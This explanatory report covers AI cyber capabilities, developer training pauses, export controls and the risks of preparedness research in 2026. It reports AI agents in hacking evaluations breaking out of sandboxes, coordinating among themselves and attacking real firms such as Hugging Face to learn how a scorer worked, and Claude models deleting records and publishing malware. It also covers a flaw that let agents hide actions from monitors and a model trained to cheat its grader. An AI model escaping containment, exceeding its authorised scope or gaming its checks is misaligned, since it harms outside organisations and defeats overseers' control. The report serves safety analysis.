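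The Plex media server is a clearer example of a wasted head start. Its developer fixed four serious flaws in early August, and owners had more than two months to update before a researcher published an explanation of the flaws on 16 October. The next day, attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software on unpatched servers. Most Plex servers run in homes and small offices, where people often leave software alone until it stops working.

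Even people who try to patch can make mistakes. Alpine Linux, which makes a small version of Linux, mistakenly installed GitLab 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5. It later upgraded to 19.3.6 to remove another serious flaw, but the flaw remained because Alpine's setup used a different copy of the Ruby programming language. Attackers had targeted the server between the two upgrades. Alpine found no evidence that they had succeeded but could not rule it out, so it rebuilt the server and replaced its passwords and keys. An AI agent that checked whether each fix had worked could help with such mistakes, and might do more for safety than one that found another hundred flaws.

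### Biological defences take longer

Biological defence has a similar chain, but more of its steps involve physical work. Defenders must recognise a new disease, design a treatment or vaccine, test it, manufacture it and deliver it. AI may shorten the design step, which is often quick already. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on trials and production, and the trials had to wait for volunteers to develop immunity and encounter the virus.

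Unlike a software patch, which a company can copy to a million computers at almost no cost, protective equipment has to be made one item at a time. Kevin Esvelt estimates that essential workers are about a tenth of the US population, which implies around 34 million people. At his upper figure of $300 each, equipping them would cost about $10 billion. A rich country could afford that, but if factories could make two million respirators a month, making enough would take 17 months. Genetic monitoring at airports needs laboratories, trained staff and a steady budget, and it helps only if governments act on what it finds.

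DNA-order screening should be one of the quicker measures to introduce, because suppliers can do most of it with software. It is still incomplete because the US requirement covers only federally funded researchers. Closing that gap requires a rule covering all suppliers and someone to enforce it, rather than better software.

A head start of 4 to 7 months would give defenders time to buy some protective equipment or improve a screening tool, but only if the money and legal powers already existed.

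### The offence-defence balance

Early access to AI favours defenders when software is well maintained and one company can update millions of machines. The company can see the code, fix a flaw once and distribute the patch before most attackers know about the flaw. Attackers have the advantage when software is neglected, because they can use AI to exploit a flaw within hours of the patch being published, while the owners take weeks to install it or never do.

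Many defenders expect the next year or two to be difficult. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer whose post Sundararajan quotes, wrote on 22 October that things would "get a lot worse before they get better" and that defenders had to hold on for about 18 months. He urged security leaders to ask their boards for help with "the basics" rather than AI. This fits the October cases, where slow updates and exposed management pages did more harm than a lack of AI. Clinton gave no calculation for the 18 months, and Anthropic sells models to defenders, so the figure is best read as an informed guess.

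In the long run, defenders have one important advantage, which is that a flaw they remove everywhere is gone for good. Suppose a program gains *n* new flaws a year and its maintainers find and fix a fraction *f* of the existing ones each year. The number of flaws settles where the two are equal, at

*n*/*f*.

If a program gains 100 new flaws a year and defenders fix 10% of its existing flaws each year, the total settles at 1,000. If AI raises the share fixed to 40%, the total eventually falls to 250. After 18 months, though, about 660 flaws would remain, and attackers with similar models would also be searching for them more quickly.

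The calculation is illustrative, and the real result could be less favourable. If programmers use AI to write far more code and new flaws rise from 100 a year to 400, the total stays at 1,000 despite the faster repairs. If nobody maintains a program, *f* is zero and its flaws never go away. Some fixes may also introduce new flaws.

AI might also reduce the number of new flaws. In October Anthropic said it had checked more than 100 open-source libraries using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. Sundararajan, who does research in this area, points out that such a proof is only as good as the specification, so people still have to check whether the specification describes what the program should do. Formal verification could still remove whole classes of flaws from small, widely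 used components, which would help defenders more than attackers.

The long-run case for defence is weaker in biology, because nobody can patch the human body against every future virus. Cleaner air comes closest to such a patch, because it protects against new airborne viruses as well as known ones for as long as somebody maintains the equipment. Until such defences are common, giving defenders early access to AI would do little to remove the advantage of an attacker with a dangerous virus.

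## Whether one actor's restraint is matched by others

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because it expected other developers to carry on. In the second half of 2026, several developers and two governments held back in some way, and their restraint gives some evidence about whether others follow.

A company that holds back soon after a rival may be copying it. But it may also have had a scare of its own, or be responding to a government that is pressing every company at once. Timing alone is a poor guide. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance in any month of pausing something because of a problem in their own systems. The chance that at least one of them pauses in the month after a rival does is

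1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%,

even if none of them pays any attention to the rival. Imitation would be easier to recognise in a company that had no recent incident, faced no new rule and said it was matching someone else.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions in July, straight after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored these uses one at a time. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI later said it had restarted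 the largest run on 28 August.

In another pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed on 1 October, after tightening network restrictions and setting teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its training environments.

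While training was still paused, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Both training pauses have ended, but it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra will ever be released. OpenAI still developed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI had tested by December. Help Net Security reports that the successor broke into AISI's hardened network in a median of 15.4 hours for $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

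These pauses look like independent caution, since OpenAI was responding to problems with its own models and did not make its restraint conditional on anyone else's. OpenAI also acted on its restraint, reporting "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Rivals had little opportunity to match OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI described the August pause in the past tense, and did not disclose until 23 October that the September pause had ended three weeks earlier. A competitor that had stopped training to match the September pause would have stayed paused for those three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

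The pauses were also short compared with the lag between open-weight models and the frontier in cyber skills, which AISI estimates at 4 to 7 months. That range is three months wide, so nobody could detect the effect of an 11-day pause on the lag.

### How other companies responded

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The statement came soon after OpenAI's announcement, but Anthropic had its own reason to stop because it had reported break-ins by its own models that summer. Like OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic's covered only part of the company's work.

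Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay in September while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. His example supports the idea that, even without an agreement, companies will hold back a model that worries them. It does not show that a company would do so if it were less easily worried, or if its model endangered outsiders more than the company itself.

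Anthropic and Google did not delay their announcements to match OpenAI's 11-day pause. During the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although Google restricted initial access. The launches are weaker evidence about whether the two companies kept training models during the pause, because they must have done most of the training for these models earlier.

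In the clearest case of matching, Sam Altman agreed with the aim of Dario Amodei's September essay and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded outside evaluators, according to ANI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", which expressed agreement but no commitment.

Admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than stopping a training run, so this episode does not show that companies would match a pause. But evaluators could make a later pause easier to match by telling other companies whether it was real. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI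 told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. To reassure a rival, evaluators would need to verify fixes as well as find problems, and be free to publish what they learned.

### Moonshot's filtered model

Developers of open-weight models can only show restraint before release. On 24 October Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, The Business Times).

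K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to the launch post on Kimi, Moonshot's website. One likely reason for the higher score is that filtering new training data would not remove what K3 had already learned.

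TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot published the weights in early November. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (in Chinese) reports that the model ranked first among open-weight models, and 13th overall, on a leaderboard drawn from more than 17,500 real user sessions. The leaderboard compares general usefulness and does not measure hacking ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 but do not appear to have published a follow-up that covers K3.1 Pro.

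Outsiders cannot repeat Moonshot's comparison unless the company gives them the unfiltered version, but they could retrain the published model on cyber material and measure how quickly the missing skill returned. If a few hundred dollars of training restored it, the filter would stop only attackers who did not try retraining the model. The model's size may be a greater obstacle for individuals. Even compressed, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold, so most people would have to rent computers to run it.

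Moonshot also published scores for competing models:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's internal test | 81.0 | 85.7 | 57.1 | not given |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | not given | 54.4 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | not given | 15.0 | 42.4 |

An attacker can use whichever available model works best. On Moonshot's internal test, the unfiltered version of its model scored 90.5, while DeepSeek's model had the best score of the released open-weight models in the table, at 85.7. The filter lowered the score of Moonshot's model by 9.5 points, but it lowered the best score available to attackers by only 4.8, about half as much, because they could use DeepSeek's model instead. If DeepSeek's model had scored 91, the filter would not have lowered the best available score on this test at all.

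ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete exploit. K3.1 Pro scored well above GLM-5.3, so its release may have given attackers a better open-weight tool for this task, even with the filter. AISI and CAISI had used the same benchmark in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall in that assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Different testers produced the two sets of results, so they may not be comparable, but neither suggests that open-weight models have stopped improving at hacking.

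Other companies besides Moonshot also held back. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. They link these decisions to a Chinese government proposal of 16 October. Government pressure better explains why several companies acted within weeks of one another than imitation does.

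It is less certain that Moonshot was responding to the proposal, because its announcement came only eight days later. Filtering the data, retraining a model of that size and testing both versions would probably take longer, so the company may have acted on its own concerns or on earlier signals from officials. DeepSeek is not among the companies that Ding and Anderson describe as cutting back. Citing the security company CrowdStrike, they report that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

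### China's draft export controls

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 would face outright export bans and the other 26 would need licences. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the bans would cover AI systems that generate or alter malicious code. AI tools that help find vulnerabilities would face restrictions.

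The ministries allowed a month for comments before deciding on the final rules. In mid-November, Ding and Anderson still described the ban as a proposal. But a registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and those already exporting them must register too. ChinaTalk thinks the government wants this information to help it decide what to license.

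China's Commerce Ministry said it wanted to stop "non-state actors or malicious entities" from attacking critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. This is close to the American case for nonproliferation. But the controls would also protect a Chinese advantage. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these cyber capabilities as strategic assets. The rules apply only to exports, so Chinese companies and government agencies could keep developing the same tools at home.

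The effect of China's draft export controls on attackers would depend heavily on how officials treat open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict models trained on data the government considers important if they have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the size threshold. However, the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. The controls will do little to keep capable models from criminals if officials routinely approve free downloads, but they could have a much larger effect if officials treat a general model that can write exploits as a banned malware tool.

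### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The firmest American record of cooperation with China is a White House fact sheet released on 25 September, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. It announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for discussing serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. The details were still unsettled when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* (in Portuguese).

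Before that meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. The day after it, he told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Such an agreement would go further than the two countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons.

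The Chinese accounts were vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting. The White House had not published a summary by 20 November, when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The military commitment therefore rests on one official's television interview until the governments publish matching texts.

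None of these measures requires either country to slow down. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He later told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not let anyone stifle the technology.

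Chinese officials have been less blunt, but they have not offered to slow down. An official at China's main planning agency told reporters in November that the country would build security measures into AI development. The Chinese government also objects to limits on the country's computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Both governments seem willing to limit particular uses and exports while competing to build the most capable systems.

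### Whether holding back alone is futile

People who call unilateral restraint futile usually mean that nobody else will follow, that the danger will arrive just as soon, and that whoever holds back will fall behind. The events of 2026 have different implications for each claim.

No rival appears to have stopped training because OpenAI did. That supports the view that rivals won't match one company's restraint, although OpenAI never asked anyone to join it. Companies matched a promise about evaluators within days, but that promise took little to keep. Several Chinese companies accepted some loss of capability when their government was pressing all of them. The last two cases suggest that developers will hold back when they give up little or when they expect their competitors to face the same pressure.

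If a company's own agents might escape during training, pausing to secure them lowers that risk whatever its rivals do. The claim that the danger will arrive just as soon even if one company pauses is therefore wrong for this kind of danger. It is stronger for misuse, because attackers can turn to another developer's model. Even then, Moonshot's figures suggest that withholding a capability can deny attackers some of it when the best substitute is slightly worse, though perhaps only until the next release.

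OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground by pausing. Its pauses totalled 25 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that it remained near the frontier. That is reassuring for a company considering a short pause after an incident, but it is weak evidence of how far a company would fall behind if it stopped for six months while everyone else continued.

To test properly whether rivals would match its restraint, a leading company could announce in advance a six-month halt to training runs above a stated size and have outside evaluators confirm it. The test would be most informative if rivals had suffered no recent incident and no government had just issued a new rule. If rivals postponed scheduled runs, that would be strong evidence of imitation. If they kept to their schedules and overtook the company that had stopped, Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise would look much stronger.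 In a less demanding test, each company would pledge to pause if named rivals did the same. If a company refused even that, it would be hard to argue that only a lack of trust was holding it back.

China's final export rules may provide more evidence about why Moonshot and Tencent filter their training data. If the rules exempt open-weight models and both companies keep filtering anyway, government pressure cannot be the whole explanation. If DeepSeek then starts filtering too, imitation becomes more plausible. But if DeepSeek's next open-weight model scores above 90.5% on Moonshot's test, attackers will have the ability that Moonshot withheld, and the filter will have delayed them only by the time between the two releases.

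## Whether preparing for a threat can be kept apart from creating it

Moonshot knew how much hacking ability its filter had removed only because it had also built a version without the filter and tested that version on attacks. Much preparedness research has the same problem, because researchers can't measure how well a safeguard works without building the more dangerous version that lacks it.

Research to prepare for a threat can do harm in four ways. It can create a capability that nobody had before. It can spread knowledge of that capability through publications, leaks or the people who did the work. It can alarm rivals, who see dangerous work and cannot verify its purpose. It can also cause an accident. Not doing the research avoids these risks, but defenders who never study an attack may stockpile the wrong medicine or release a model without knowing what it can do.

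### The biodefence projects disclosed in 2001

The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, lists three secret American projects on biological weapons that The New York Times revealed in September 2001. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency used off-the-shelf materials to build a plant that could produce harmless stand-ins for anthrax. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to engineer a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already developed.

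Defenders could reasonably want the information these projects would provide. According to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, the CIA feared that the Soviet bomb was for sale and built its own model only after failing to buy one. The model had no fuse and could not have worked as a bomb. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the DIA wanted to know how much of a threat the anthrax strain posed to American troops and civilians (International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001)). If the existing vaccine did not work against the strain, soldiers who relied on it would not know they were unprotected.

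The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It separately bans weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. A small amount of anthrax for testing a vaccine fits the first rule fairly easily, but a model bomb is harder to reconcile with the second. After the CIA's tests ended in 2000, some American officials argued that the tests had broken the treaty. The Bush administration said all the work complied.

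The treaty is hard to apply here because a bomb built to study an enemy's weapon can look the same as one built for use. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* calls such work "threat assessment" and places it in a wide grey area between permitted defence and banned offence. It regards detectors, air filters and training for emergency workers as clearly defensive.

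The projects looked worse because the United States had, earlier that year, rejected a draft protocol that would have let other countries check compliance with the treaty. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, report that few countries had expected the United States to reject the negotiations as well as the text. Clarke denied that keeping the projects secret had anything to do with the decision, but she also said the protocol would make biodefence very hard. A foreign government could not tell from this whether the United States was protecting vaccine research or hiding weapons research. Even American allies said privately that they would have objected openly if not for the attacks of 11 September.

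Secrecy also weakened control within the US government. Clarke said officials from several agencies had reviewed the work thoroughly. But former Clinton officials said the White House had not known the full extent of the work, and that the Pentagon had never told it about the germ plant. The projects caused distrust, but it is unclear whether they led any other country to expand its own weapons research.

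### Making pathogens more dangerous

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such changes often happen naturally, but the policy dispute is about experiments on dangerous pathogens. For example, a laboratory might alter a bird flu virus to learn which mutations would let it spread between mammals. Health agencies could then watch for those mutations in wild birds. But the laboratory would have created a more dangerous virus that might escape, and publishing the result could help someone else make it.

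In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with expert review. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports critics' complaint that neither policy restricted much. They say the government kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, and that the review panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Health officials have denied that the Wuhan work met the official definition. The pause is hard to assess if the two sides cannot agree on which experiments it covered.

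The Biden administration's replacement was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it. Universities had already drawn up plans to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), which sets the current rules, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It defines this research by its results, which include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible and helping it resist vaccines or drugs, if the consequences for society could be serious. An experiment that might produce such a result needs a recommendation from a new independent body, which must make sure the work stays outside the banned category and should normally decide within 90 days.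 A scientist who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The policy does not ban the development of vaccines and treatments, but it could ban experiments that test whether a virus can become resistant to a drug, which researchers might need to run to learn whether the drug will keep working. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) think that restricting carefully regulated research could weaken preparedness. In Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, the American Society for Microbiology gives a similar warning about outbreaks. The concern is plausible, but nobody can count the outbreaks that a cancelled experiment would have helped to contain, or the accidents it would have caused.

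The ban reduces the chance that federal money will create a dangerous pathogen, but stopping privately funded research would require a new law. The ban also exempts most work done purely on computers, including designing new biological agents, unless a foreign organisation on a restricted list is involved. The rules apply if a federally funded scientist proposes to make the designed organism, but by then the design exists, and someone the rules don't cover could copy it.

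### Mirror life

The policy treats creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet done, as dangerous gain-of-function research. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that the molecules of life have a fixed "handedness", which is right for DNA and left for proteins. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. Immune systems, predators and most medicines work against organisms of the natural handedness, so a mirror bacterium might evade them all and do irreversible harm to people, animals, plants and ecosystems.

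At the end of 2024, an international group of scientists warned that creating a mirror organism would threaten human existence (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). In March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make one was growing because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

Other scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. He and others oppose a broad moratorium on early research and say such work could have medical benefits. For example, mirror-image proteins seem to last longer in the body, which could make them useful as drugs. An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025)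 also thought the warning paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs already available.

Defenders could study some of these questions without making the organism. They could expose human cells to single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. By symmetry, the mirror image of an antibiotic should work on mirror bacteria as the original does on ordinary ones. It is harder to decide whether to build a mirror ribosome, the mirror image of the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

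One proposal is to agree on points at which researchers would stop and deliberate before continuing. A response in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* calls this an excellent procedure for legitimate researchers but says it would not restrain someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe. In RAND's full strategy, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say the United States should commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. They would treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies", which suggests backup plans within strict limits. The case for staying ahead of rivals is weak for mirror life, because having a mirror bacterium would not protect a country from somebody else's.

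Whether to study a danger depends heavily on how likely it is to arrive anyway. Let *a* be the chance that attackers will get a capability without the research, and let *s* be the amount by which the research raises that chance. Suppose that the research also lets defenders prevent a fraction *d* of the damage *L*. The expected damage is *aL* without the research and (*a* + *s*)(1 − *d*)*L* with it. Leaving aside accidents and the reactions of rivals, the research is therefore worth doing only if

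*s* < *ad* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose the research would prevent 30% of the damage from an attack. If attackers would have a 1% chance of getting the capability without the research, it does more harm than good once it raises that chance by about 0.4 percentage points. If they would have a 50% chance, the research could raise it by as much as 21 points before doing more harm than good. If they would have a 90% chance, the research would be worth doing even if it made them certain to get the capability. People who think mirror life is remote therefore have reason to avoid research that brings it even slightly closer. The case for studying AI's hacking skills is stronger because open-weight models acquire many of them within months.

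### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to learn what safeguards they need. In July 2026 it used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not apply all the safeguards it puts on its public models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It intended most of the agents to work separately, without internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may have had no solution.

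Some agents stuck on these tasks found ways to reach one another and the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had already worked out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

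The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Agents broke into a customer's application on another cloud service and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

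Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and using the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant those messages were, and the tests resumed after some repairs. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected the alarm to the attack the next day.

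Part of this risk came from the purpose of the test, since OpenAI could not measure how well a model attacks if the model refused to attack. But the test did not require OpenAI to leave the agents unmonitored, as it did. The company was already monitoring models' written reasoning in much of its other work, and it says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The test was also less urgent than one needed to decide on a release, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

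OpenAI isolated that model's weights, paused some training, and now requires monitoring when any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is tested with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also teaching its models to stop and report when a task is impossible, which addresses one cause of the incident more directly than stronger barriers do.

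### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, Claude was told to find a secret on a fictional network and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the test environment.

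Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software online, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company but stopped after it identified the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the attacks.

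Serious failures were rare, with three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but companies run these tests many thousands of times. If incidents were independent and continued at the same rate, another 100,000 runs would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one. The true rate may have been higher, because Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its review had missed.

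Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. Internal tests resumed fairly soon, and outside tests of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August, according to Reuters. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the practices the company now asks outside testers to follow. They should seal the test environment and check it before every test, make sure that each task has a solution, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it throughout. During the halt, Anthropic had no new outside evidence about how well its unreleased models could hack. That was reasonable for a few weeks of repairs, but a permanent halt would have left the company and its customers unsure what the models could do.

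The breaches also led Anthropic to conclude by September that its models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and had acted recklessly. Its earlier tests had missed this problem. In July it had thought the breaches were mostly operational failures, because Claude had said that it believed the targets were part of a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate British government test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project but failed (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

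Researchers can study dangerous AI behaviour with less danger to outsiders by simulating the results of a model's actions. Anthropic deliberately made a model more dangerous by training it on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. The resulting model would attack companies and give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy the grader. Another AI model simulated the results of its actions, so its attacks could not reach a real company. However, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is in a simulation, so some uncertainty remains about what it would do in the real world.

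### Ways to reduce the costs

The table shows how four proposals would affect the costs of preparedness research if they worked as intended.

| Proposal | Creating the capability | Spreading knowledge | Alarming rivals | Causing an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour research that helps defence more than attack | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Limit access and publication | Leaves | Reduces | Can worsen | Reduces slightly |
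| Allow outside inspection | Leaves | Can worsen slightly | Reduces | Reduces |
| Require a written safety case | Reduces if reviewers can stop the work | Mostly leaves | Leaves unless rivals can check it | Reduces |

Funding agencies could favour research that helps defenders more than attackers, which would apply Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to the choice of research. Before funding a project, an agency would ask what defenders and attackers could each do with the results, and which of them would use the results sooner. This test would favour work on respirators over work on vaccine-resistant anthrax. American history gives the approach some support. Between 1941 and 1969, US research on biological threats produced a stockpile of weapons but few medical defences. After the United States gave up those weapons, an unclassified military medical programme improved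 the defences without an accompanying offensive programme.

The approach reduces every downside when a safer project can replace a dangerous one. It is less useful when defenders need the dangerous thing itself. A laboratory cannot be sure that a vaccine works against a resistant strain without testing it on that strain, and a search for software flaws helps whoever gets the results. Researchers may also overrate how defensive their own work is, so someone else should compare the projects.

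The 2026 pathogen policy requires scientists with potentially dangerous projects to plan for cybersecurity, laboratory access and early disclosure to journals. Limits on access and publication slow the spread of knowledge and can keep careless people away from the work, but the capability still exists. The leak of the PHP flaws before their patch was ready shows that even a restricted group may not keep a secret for long.

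Secrecy also makes rivals more suspicious, as it did in 2001, and can hide warnings from people who need them. OpenAI might have stopped its tests in time if the people handling the July security problem had understood what colleagues saw in May. A sensible compromise is to publish the failure and its causes but withhold details that would help an attacker. Outsiders then have to trust the organisation to choose what to leave out, unless someone independent has seen the withheld details.

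Outside inspectors can tell others whether the work matches its stated purpose, and may notice hazards that staff have missed. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting records for METR, so preparing for the inspection was useful even before it began. The agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

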